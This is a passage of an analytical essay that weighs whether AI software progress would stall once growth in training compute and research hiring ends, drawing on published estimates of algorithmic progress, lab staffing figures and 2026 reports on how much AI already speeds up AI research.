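The equation includes the compute that researchers use for experiments but not the compute in the final training run. This omission matters because the percentage of compute that a better method saves can depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the most important methods save a far larger percentage in large runs than in small ones.

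Researchers took a small modern language model, replaced its components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components each saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements they tested made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network standard before 2017. Multiplying the separate savings would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Published estimates for other advances, including better data, bring the total to a factor of about 76. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

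To find the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. Nearly all leading models today are Transformers. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at a fairly poor level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolating the trend to the compute used in 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. Labs also learned in 2022 to train on more text relative to the size of the model, which added a factor of 3.7 at that scale. The remaining improvements added a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

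On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and a better balance of text and model size account for 88% of the total software gain, and both depend on scale. As labs bought more chips, they got more out of ideas they already had, and this appears in the statistics as software progress. For a very small training run, held constant at 10^16 operations, the software gain over a decade might be only 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware.

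Software progress would not necessarily fall by 88% if compute stopped growing. The Transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2017 levels of compute, so the invention itself brought a large gain. But the further gains from using it in ever larger training runs would end, and labs would need new inventions to replace them.

The researchers also extrapolated a very long way, extending a trend from models with at most 29 million parameters by about five orders of magnitude in compute. They covered methods only up to 2023, which leaves out reasoning training. Reinforcement learning may well show the same pattern, since Ho cites experiments in which better algorithms made performance rise faster with compute.

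A second set of experiments also found slow progress at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined each year's published training recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collection, using up to 10^19 operations per run. Over the period, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Efficiency rose by a factor of only 1.57 a year between the 2019 recipe and data and those of 2025. If software improved only at this rate after compute stopped growing, progress would be slow enough for a stall.

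That rate is probably too low for the best labs. Patel and Han tested general knowledge with fairly easy questions, used only public methods, and left out synthetic training data and everything after pretraining. They also argue that better recipes helped mainly by stopping large training runs from breaking down. This let labs use more chips, but it is of little help to a lab that can't get more.

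### How spending can rise without buying software

A lab's total spending is a poor measure of how much research it does, because much of the compute goes to other things. Whitfill and colleagues assume that OpenAI spent nothing on running models for customers in 2022, the year it released ChatGPT. By 2024 that cost was substantial, but Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's compute went to experiments. Based on Epoch's breakdown, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training runs use about a tenth of the compute for research and training combined.

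The share of OpenAI's compute that serves customers has probably grown since 2024, along with the company's revenue. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 30 for customers. A year later it has 250 units and uses 150 for customers. Its total compute has grown by 150%, but the amount left for research and training has grown by only 43%, from 70 units to 100. Investors want this shift, since the lab earns back their money by serving customers.

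Outsiders can't tell how far the shift has gone. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the biggest unknowns in the field include how labs divide their research spending among staff, data, experiments and running their own models, and how fast software efficiency is growing inside the labs.

Labs also waste money by duplicating each other's research. The leading labs publish little about their best methods, so several may pay to discover the same one. If SpaceX triples its investment in 2027, the industry's total will rise sharply, but xAI will spend part of the increase rediscovering what its competitors already know. This duplication is a reason for λ to be below 1 in the ideas production function.

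Experiments near the scale of the best models also become more expensive. Ho reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The opposite problem may be worse. Gundlach and colleagues note that some methods could look useless in a small test and help only in a large one, so a lab might reject a successor to the Transformer because it tested it only at small scale.

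To avoid both mistakes, a lab needs tests that grow with its final training runs. Suppose it uses nine times as much compute for experiments as for the final run, in line with the assumption about OpenAI, and a reliable test takes 1% of the final run's compute. It can then run 900 tests. If the cost of the final run rises from $100 million to $10 billion, the cost of each test rises from $1 million to $100 million, and the lab can still run only 900 tests while spending a hundred times as much. On Nesov's projection for 2028, a 1% test would take about 20 times as much compute as training GPT-4 did.

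Labs run many small experiments, look for a trend as size increases, and save the large tests for the most promising ideas. This works well for methods with smooth trends and badly for those that only help beyond a certain size.

### Progress without more compute

Ho points out that AI improved over the year before he wrote, even though training compute had not grown much. If software progress depended mainly on larger training runs, it should have slowed. He thinks the improvement more likely came from better data, including the practice problems that developers use for reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, so developers can buy software progress fairly directly, without waiting for a new design.

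Models have also improved greatly with fixed or falling training compute. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a broad multiple-choice exam. This implies software progress of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. On some tests, reasoning training improved results by roughly as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though the models then cost more to run.

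Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a very small model, one at GPT-2's level, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This seems to conflict with the slow progress that Patel and Han found. Part of the difference may arise because Cunningham and colleagues measured time, and some techniques make chips work faster without reducing the number of operations. But the result suggests that researchers can find large savings without large experiments.

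DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, seemed to come close to OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute. This is weaker evidence against a stall than it looks, because if DeepSeek trained partly on the answers of stronger models, as Ho thinks possible, it depended on someone else having paid for those models. Followers can catch up with the best system very quickly, but if it stops improving, they soon have nothing left to copy. Rapid catch-up does show that developers can greatly reduce the compute needed for a known ability, which leaves more for other experiments.

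Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute. But labs have not yet had to work without that growth, so past progress can't show what they would do if it stopped. When chips were plentiful, the quickest way to improve a model was often to make it larger, and researchers had good reason to work on making that possible. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that improve models of the size they can already train.

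If the final training run stayed the same size, their large experiments would also stop getting more expensive, and a 1% test would cost less each year as chips improved. If price-performance improved by Todd's factor of 1.7 a year, the lab that could afford 900 tests could afford about 1,500 a year later and 2,600 the year after on the same budget. It would then need enough researchers with ideas worth testing.

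## What happens when recruits from other fields run out

So far, the leading labs have found researchers by hiring very fast. During 2023, Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). It therefore grew about 2.7-fold a year. OpenAI planned to expand from roughly 4,500 people to 8,000 by the end of 2026, which meant hiring about 12 a day, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*.

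Premise 4 requires this inflow of recruits to end and software progress to slow as a result. The arithmetic shows that the inflow will almost certainly end, but it is much less clear how much software progress would slow.

### How many of the new staff are researchers

Estimates of OpenAI's staff growth differ. Whitfill and colleagues use an Epoch AI figure of 1.6-fold a year, while *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses about 2.3-fold for the period since late 2022. Epoch AI's *AI companies* database counts full-time permanent staff where possible, but it relies on company statements and press reports that don't all measure the same thing.

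These totals also include salespeople, lawyers and accountants. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that research made up only 12% of the open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in March 2026. Sales and related work made up 31% and 28%, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Job advertisements are a rough guide, since one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, and some of the advertised engineers probably help with research too. But a count of actual staff suggests the same shift. By mid-November 2026 the two companies had about 800 engineers working inside customers' businesses, most of them hired within a year, according to Mint's *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers*.

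A lab's total staff can grow much faster than its number of researchers. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, 400 of them researchers, and doubles its staff. If 12% of the new hires are researchers, the lab ends up with 520 researchers, an increase of 30%.

A lab can also grow without the field growing. When Anthropic hires someone from OpenAI or from a university AI group, the number of people working on AI stays the same. Ho and Whitfill think that academic AI research has grown more slowly than the labs, so a count that included both would show slower growth. The field may even lose something when an academic moves to a lab, because universities publish their methods and the labs mostly don't. The labs rely on such work. Ho and Whitfill cite the Transformer, which uses residual connections, a technique that owes a great deal to computer vision research.

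Shulman gave Patel a rough count of the whole field in 2023. DeepMind had about a thousand people, OpenAI a few hundred and Anthropic fewer. Adding Facebook, Google and others brought the total to thousands or tens of thousands. He wanted to count only people who develop new methods, not those who adapt existing ones to a particular business.

He named physics and other parts of computer science as sources of recruits but didn't say what share came from each. Some of the best-known people in AI came from other fields. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic who helped discover scaling laws, was a theoretical physicist. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund.

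### How soon the pool would empty

Suppose that AI employs 2% of the world's researchers (an illustrative figure) and that this number grows by 60% a year while the total stays the same. AI's share would be 8% after three years, 21% after five and 54% after seven. After nine years it would have to exceed 100%, so by then AI research could grow only as fast as the whole research workforce, at a few per cent a year.

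The result depends little on the starting point. If AI employed 0.5% of researchers instead of 2%, it would pass half of all researchers only three years later. If the total workforce grew by 4% a year, AI would reach that point about seven months later.

In practice the limit would come much sooner, because most scientists can't easily do AI research or don't want to. If one researcher in ten could usefully switch, a field that started with 2% of all researchers would run out of recruits in about three and a half years.

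However, Shulman pointed out that much of the labs' work is engineering rather than science, including building clusters and splitting a large model across many chips. He thought that if better AI became valuable enough, a company would want every software engineer who could contribute anything. This would make the pool much larger, but at 60% growth a year, tripling it would make it last only two years and four months longer.

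Students are the other source of recruits. AI can attract a larger share of them too, but that share is also limited. A doctorate takes about five years, so most people who begin one in 2026 will not finish until 2031.

### Why new recruits may help less before then

When a workforce grows by 60% a year, at least 37% of its members have been there for less than a year. If people do half as much useful work in their first year, the workforce gets about 81% as much done as the same number of experienced people would. This would soften the slowdown when the hiring boom ended, because output would still rise by about 23%, with no additional people, as the last newcomers learned the job. That increase is equal to about five months of growth at the old rate.

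Later recruits may also be less suited to the work. The physicists who moved early were probably those who already wrote a lot of code and found AI interesting. But AI was obscure then and paid less, and current salaries may attract able people who would never have considered the field ten years ago. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

There is also a limit to how many people can usefully work at once. Ho and Whitfill note that the usual ideas production function has no such limit, so it implies that an infinite number of researchers would make software progress infinitely fast. But even an unlimited supply of people like Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models, would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the benefit of more research depends on how good the software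 already is, so that adding people soon stops helping. This version is more realistic but harder to estimate from data.

Competition for staff can turn a larger hiring budget into higher pay. Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in its latest reported quarter, 3.5 times the $489 million it spent a year earlier (Hale, 2026, *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*). If its headcount grew 2.7-fold, its average rate, then the cost per employee rose by about 30%, and roughly four-fifths of the growth in payroll (on a logarithmic scale) came from adding staff.

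The first half of 2026 looks worse, because Anthropic's personnel costs were nearly six times those of a year before and its cost per employee had more than doubled. But $1.9 billion of the increase was in stock and only $510 million in cash, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic's valuation rose enormously over the same period, so these figures probably overstate how much more it had to offer to compete for staff. They also cover all employees, so pay may have risen much more for the few researchers whom every lab wants.

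Anthropic could afford far more researchers than it has. Its revenue over the year to September was $6.6 million per employee, about five times what an employee costs at the latest quarterly rate. Yet only an eighth of its advertised roles were in research. Either it can't find enough suitable people, in which case the shortage of recruits in premise 4 may already have begun, or it doesn't have the compute to keep many more of them busy, in which case that shortage may hardly matter.

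### The record of the chip industry

The best-known evidence that research needs ever more people comes from computer chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, compares the steady improvement of chips with the number of researchers behind it. The industry came to need 18 times as many researchers to keep the same percentage growth, so each one contributed about 94% less. Shulman took his figures for computer hardware from this paper.

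The million-fold improvement in computing per dollar that made Shulman optimistic is about 20 doublings, and an 18-fold increase in researchers is just over four. Computing per dollar therefore doubled between four and five times for each doubling in the number of researchers. The yearly figures Patel quoted from the paper, 35% growth in transistor density and 7% growth in researchers, give nearly the same ratio.

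That ratio is encouraging only if AI systems do the research. If humans do it, the 7% annual growth in researchers is the important figure. If the number of chip researchers had grown by only 1% a year, the long-run formula implies that chips would eventually have improved by about 4.5% a year instead of 35%. Their density would then have doubled every 16 years instead of every two or three.

The slowdown in chips would have been gradual, though. If researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), the rate of improvement would have taken about 15 years to halve after the workforce stopped growing. The same calculation with Ho and Whitfill's estimates for AI software gives about ten months if both staff and research compute are frozen. The time is shorter because AI software has been improving nearly four times as fast as chips did and, by these estimates, each gain makes the next one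 harder to a greater degree. The chip industry's long, steady progress is therefore no reason to expect AI software to keep up its pace for a decade after staff and compute stop growing.

Shulman's estimate for AI software is less pessimistic. He told Patel that each doubling of software efficiency takes perhaps 25% to 35% more effort than the one before, so each doubling of effort yields between two and three doublings of efficiency. Ho and Whitfill's figure is slightly below one. They include compute in research effort, and compute has grown much faster than staff, so by their measure the labs have put in far more effort for the same progress.

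### What slower hiring does to software progress

In the long-run formula, software growth equals λ/β times a weighted average of the growth in research compute and research staff. Ho and Whitfill estimated the weights for OpenAI from its spending. In a competitive market, an input's weight should equal its share of the research budget, and they guessed that compute's share was between 59% and 75%. They therefore gave compute a weight of 0.67, which leaves 0.33 for staff.

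Whitfill and colleagues cite this article but give the 0.67 to researchers. This appears to be a slip, because Ho and Whitfill's value for λ/β depends on giving it to compute:

λ/β = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95

Here 1.1, 1.3 and 0.85 are the yearly growth rates of software, compute and staff, as logarithms. With the weights swapped, the result would be 1.10. The mistake makes hiring look much more effective than it is. If compute stopped growing while OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, the swapped weights imply that software would still improve 1.35-fold a year, compared with only 1.16-fold under the original weights.

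The table shows what happens when hiring slows, with λ/β at 0.95 throughout. It starts with research compute growing 3.55-fold a year, the rate Nesov calculated for training compute, and staff growing 1.6-fold. Staff growth then falls to 5%. In the last row, compute growth also falls to 1.4-fold, about what a lab with a fixed budget would get from cheaper chips. As a rough check on the 3.55-fold figure, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that compute spending is growing 3-fold a year at OpenAI and 4-fold at Anthropic, though this includes compute for customers.

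| Yearly growth in inputs | Software progress, researchers weighted 0.33 | Software progress, researchers weighted 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute 3.55-fold, staff 1.6-fold | 2.6-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Compute 3.55-fold, staff 1.05-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Compute 1.4-fold, staff 1.05-fold | 1.26-fold | 1.15-fold |

With Ho and Whitfill's weights, the end of the hiring boom would reduce software growth by only 14% on a logarithmic scale. If compute growth slowed as well, software growth would fall to 24% of its original rate. Even with the swapped weights, slower hiring alone would leave software growth at 61% of its original rate. In Shulman's scenario, both inputs slow together, and in these figures the slowdown in compute matters more than the slowdown in hiring.

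The starting rate of 2.6-fold is lower than most measured rates of software progress, whose central estimates run from 2.5-fold to 10-fold. Its closeness to the popular estimate of 3-fold doesn't confirm the formula, because Ho and Whitfill assumed a rate of about 3-fold when they calculated λ/β. If the true rate is 10-fold, as Ho guessed in 2026, and the figures for input growth are right, λ/β would have to be about 2.3. Software would then still improve 1.7-fold a year in the table's last row, where both inputs have slowed. Research might be that productive, or the labs might be benefiting from things the formula leaves out, such as purchased data and ideas from universities. Even with a higher λ/β, software growth would fall to 24% of its starting rate.

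The proportions depend on how well chips can substitute for people. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two models, which gave conflicting results on whether chips and people can replace each other in a lab.

If a lab needs researchers and compute in fixed proportions, progress depends on whichever is scarcer. If researchers are scarcer, cutting staff growth from 60% to 5% would slow software progress by about 90%, however many chips the lab bought. If compute is scarcer, slower hiring would at first make no difference. I take the labs' small number of research vacancies as weak evidence that compute is scarcer at present. But if hiring slowed while compute kept multiplying by three or four each year, researchers could become the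 scarcer input within a few years.

### Whether a few people make most of the advances

Patel doubted that the number of researchers matters much. He asked how many big breakthroughs in deep learning had involved one man, Ilya Sutskever, and suggested that five or ten people like him at a lab might be responsible for most of its progress in algorithms. He also observed that OpenAI could hire less able people to take routine tasks off its best researchers, but doesn't. If he is right, the field could run out of physicists to recruit without slowing down, because the people responsible for most of its progress already work on AI.

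Shulman accepted that some researchers contribute more than ten times as much as the average employee. But he described machine learning as a largely experimental field, where people learn a lot by trying things and the engineers who make that possible are busy. He also cited other technologies as evidence that total effort predicts progress fairly well. For example, climate advocates correctly forecast that solar panels would become much cheaper, because investment and production were growing so fast from a small base.

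Recruitment from other fields has supplied some of AI's exceptional researchers, including Kaplan, who came from physics. If progress requires people above some very high standard, ten times as many recruits should supply about ten times as many of them, but the increase would help much less if progress depends on the single best person. If talent follows a bell curve, the best of 10,000 people is about 3.9 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 100,000 is only about 4.4.

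Patel's objection is therefore strongest if a lab needs one or two geniuses and can keep them. If it needs hundreds of outstanding people, the objection makes premise 4 more worrying. AI salaries have been very high for several years, so many of the most gifted physicists with any interest in AI have probably moved already. The supply of outstanding recruits could then run out well before the supply of competent ones.

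Ho and Whitfill suggest checking whether software advances repeatedly come from the same researchers. Another rough test is whether a lab's progress slows after a leading researcher leaves. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. Four months later the company released o1, its first reasoning model, and he may well have contributed to the work behind it. But OpenAI's models have kept improving in the more than two years since he left.

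## Whether AI systems can replace the missing researchers

Once labs run short of people to hire, they can still do more research if AI makes each researcher more productive or does some of the research itself. Premise 5 is that this help will come too late or be too small to prevent a stall. Evidence from late 2026 makes this the most doubtful of the five premises, though most of that evidence comes from one company.

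### The feedback loop

Shulman described the loop to Patel roughly as follows. AI takes over part of the search for better algorithms, so a lab finds them sooner. Better algorithms make the next model more capable and let the lab run more copies of it on the same chips. Those copies do more research, and the cycle repeats. Shulman thought software would matter more than chip design at this stage, because a lab can use better software immediately on every chip it owns, while a better chip design improves only chips made afterwards.

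Each round also makes the next one harder, so the loop speeds up only if a round adds more research capacity than the extra difficulty uses up. In the ideas production function, software efficiency A grows at a rate proportional to (research effort)^λ ÷ A^β. Suppose that a 1% rise in A raises research effort by *s*%. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λs − β), which rises over time only if

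(λ/β) × *s* > 1

Here λ/β is the return to research effort, the number of times software efficiency doubles in the long run for each doubling of effort. If AI does all the research and needs only chips to run on, *s* is 1, because doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If AI doesn't help at all, *s* is 0.

The table shows one case that meets the condition and one that doesn't. In both, AI does all the research without duplicating any work (λ = 1), and the first doubling of software efficiency takes eight months.

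| Doubling | Months, if λ/β is 2 | Months, if λ/β is 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8 | 8 |
| 2nd | 5.7 | 11 |
| 3rd | 4 | 16 |
| 4th | 2.8 | 23 |
| 5th | 2 | 32 |
| All five | 23 | 90 |

With a return of 2, an infinite number of doublings would fit into 27 months, which is impossible. Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that such runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models imply. He stresses the generation time, the time it takes to go around the loop once. If a lab needs three months to train and test each new model, it can't get a new generation every few weeks, however good its AI researchers are. Growth could still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite.

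Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the claim that AI systems able to handle the whole development cycle would set off a runaway loop. That claim depends heavily on whether the return is above or below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides, so nobody knows whether full automation would make software progress accelerate.

Whether the return to software research exceeds 1 matters much less for a stall than for an intelligence explosion. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.95, each doubling takes only about 4% longer than the last, and software progress would take 38 doublings to slow to a quarter of its initial rate. Even with a return of 0.67, it would take nearly five years to slow that much, compared with 13 months if research effort stayed constant. AI can therefore prevent or long postpone a stall without coming near an intelligence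 explosion, if it can do all the research.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the loop's current strength, using Epoch's index to measure capability. They put the return to research effort at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They also estimate that making software more efficient by a factor of e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points to a model's score, so each extra point requires making software about 17% more efficient.

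For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point has to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. If switching from 4.7 to 4.8 alone made Anthropic's research 15% more productive, that would meet the condition.

No one has measured that effect directly, so Cunningham and colleagues used staff surveys. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 is ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over those 16 points.

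Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration but appear to be strengthening. In the notation above, (λ/β) × *s* is about 0.56, which is already enough to delay a stall. Suppose that software is tripling every year when growth in staff and chips stops, that β is 1, and that AI's help keeps growing at this rate. Software progress would then take about six years to fall to a quarter of its initial rate, instead of less than three without AI.

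The estimate could easily be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would halve the loop's strength to 0.28. But if software efficiency is rising tenfold a year, as Ho guessed in 2026, the return to research effort is about 2.1 and the loop's strength is 1.18, above the threshold.

Money creates another feedback loop, because more capable AI earns more and labs spend the earnings on chips and data that make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that the effects of these loops add together, so the economic ones would only have to contribute another 0.44 to start a self-sustaining acceleration. That may be happening in 2026, but it offers little protection from Shulman's scenario, which begins when spending on chips can no longer multiply.

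### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without people. Anthropic had its own models rate internal work records, including Slack messages. In August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, which means that it completed most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised (AL4). In February the share had been less than 1%. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

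The share of research work that AI can do is hard to convert into a rate of progress. The forum post *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives a rule of thumb that when AI matches people at half the tasks in AI research, the effect is loosely like doubling the number of researchers, because people can concentrate on the other half. When AI matches them at 90% of the tasks, the effect is like having ten times as many researchers. By this rule, matching them at 26% is like having only about 35% more researchers (1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35).

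That leaves out the work Claude collaborates on. Suppose the 26% takes no human time, another 64% takes a third of the time it used to, and the last 10% takes as long as ever. The researchers would then get through 3.2 times as much work. The last 10% would take up almost a third of their time, so further gains would depend increasingly on whatever AI is worst at.

OpenAI reported similar progress in the same month. In *Research acceleration*, it announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. OpenAI had also said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal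 AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, but labs rarely increase a tool's compute that much unless they find it useful.

AI does well on tests of some research skills and poorly on others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI's success rate on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published results from their code and data, rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. Anthropic also compared Claude's choices about what to do next in a research project with those of its human researchers. Mythos Preview's choices were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. Recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise a piece of code, but they still fail most complex debugging problems.

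To test whether AI agents can carry out whole research projects, Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. Still, the outcome fits Anthropic's own account, in which Claude matches skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much worse at judging which goals are worth pursuing.

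All of these measures, except for the work by Kirgis and colleagues, come from companies that choose what to release. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast automated AI research. A more useful measure is whether a lab that uses AI this heavily is improving its models faster.

### Whether research has sped up

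In September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace. Later that month, it estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and it later gave a figure of 1.7 in the documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's November estimate was 1.9. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because every estimate is below 2 and METR's is higher partly because it included unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

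METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though this estimate is very uncertain, and it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. People still run the research, and staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mostly by assisting them. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

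If compute supplied about 56% of the earlier progress, as Todd's figures imply, and kept growing at the same rate, software progress must have roughly tripled for overall progress to reach 1.9 times its old pace (0.56 + 0.44 × 3 ≈ 1.9). If 80% of the acceleration came from AI, then AI alone made software progress about 2.6 times as fast, which would put Anthropic past the research-automation threshold. Even if the overall speed-up were only 1.3 times, near the bottom of METR's range, AI would have sped up software progress by 55%, just inside the range that Shulman thought sufficient to start the loop.

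These figures apply to well-specified tasks with checkable results, so METR accepts that its index may exaggerate the real improvement. It also accepts that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He reported METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

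Anthropic's staff believe the effect on their own work is far larger. Those using its best internal model estimated on average that it made them 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence. It had already warned Anthropic, in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

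The reported doubling since Mythos 5 matters more for the feedback loop than the figure of 12. Even if the staff are right, the doubling meets the 15% condition only if the newer model is less than about 4.5 index points ahead of Mythos 5. The best models gain that much in three or four months at the industry's usual pace of 14 to 16 points a year, so it is unclear whether the loop sustains itself.

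A lab can pass the research-automation threshold without having a self-sustaining loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction with a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, which counts how many further improvements of the same size each improvement leads to. Progress amplifies itself when this number is above 1. A large boost from AI can make progress fast while the number is still below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

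AI could also cause what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which progress is very fast while the gains last and then slows abruptly. For example, if training a model involves two processes that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, cutting that process's compute by a factor of 100 only reduces the total by about half. Some processes also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

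METR saw no sign that Anthropic would run into a significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

### If experiments need chips more than researchers

An AI system doing research usually has to test its ideas, and tests take compute. If a lab's chips are already busy with experiments, a million more AI researchers would mostly wait for chips to become free. They would also need chips to run on, which would leave fewer for experiments.

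The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace another. The inputs are complements if it is below 1, and the scarcer one eventually limits output. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. The table applies the standard formula to a lab whose compute stays fixed, using Ho and Whitfill's weights of 0.67 for compute and 0.33 for researchers.

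| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 12 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.8 | 1.9 times | 5 times |
| 1 | 2.3 times | No limit |
| 2 | 3.3 times | No limit |

Premise 5 very likely holds if the elasticity is 0.5, because even an infinite number of AI researchers would then raise research effort by only 50%, but it is seriously doubtful if the elasticity is 2.

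Whitfill and Wu's baseline model, which relates a lab's progress to its staff and its research compute, puts the elasticity of substitution between chips and people above 1, which implies that they are substitutes. Their second model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, so the same compute allows fewer of them each year. It puts the elasticity below 1, which implies that chips and people are complements. Both models rely on data from years when people did almost all the research. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

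Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions at the non-profit Forethought Research, doubts that compute would limit progress early on. He argues that estimates from ordinary industries are a poor guide to a lab whose research workforce suddenly grows a thousandfold. Very capable AI researchers could also use scarce chips more efficiently by choosing better experiments, making them smaller and stopping unpromising ones early. But smaller experiments do little to help find methods that only work in large training runs, and such methods have produced much of the past progress.

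Davidson also told the newsletter Transformer, in *When AI starts writing itself*, that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations. This is close to Patel's view that a few geniuses matter most, but Davidson draws the opposite conclusion. If a few dozen people produce most of the advances, an AI as good as any of them would be extremely valuable, because a lab could run thousands of copies. An AI that only matched the average engineer would add much less.

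METR's findings are some evidence against the most severe bottleneck. An elasticity of 0.5 allows at most a 50% gain. If AI has made software progress at Anthropic 2.6 times as fast, that elasticity is too low, unless compute for experiments also grew unusually fast. An elasticity of 0.8 fits much better, but it would still impose a ceiling at about five times the original research effort. The speed-up so far can't show whether AI researchers will run into a compute limit later.

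### What the labs and forecasters expect

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In May 2026 Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has considered a scenario in which AI progress stalls and thinks it unlikely. Both companies know more than outsiders about what their models can do, but they also raise money by predicting rapid progress.

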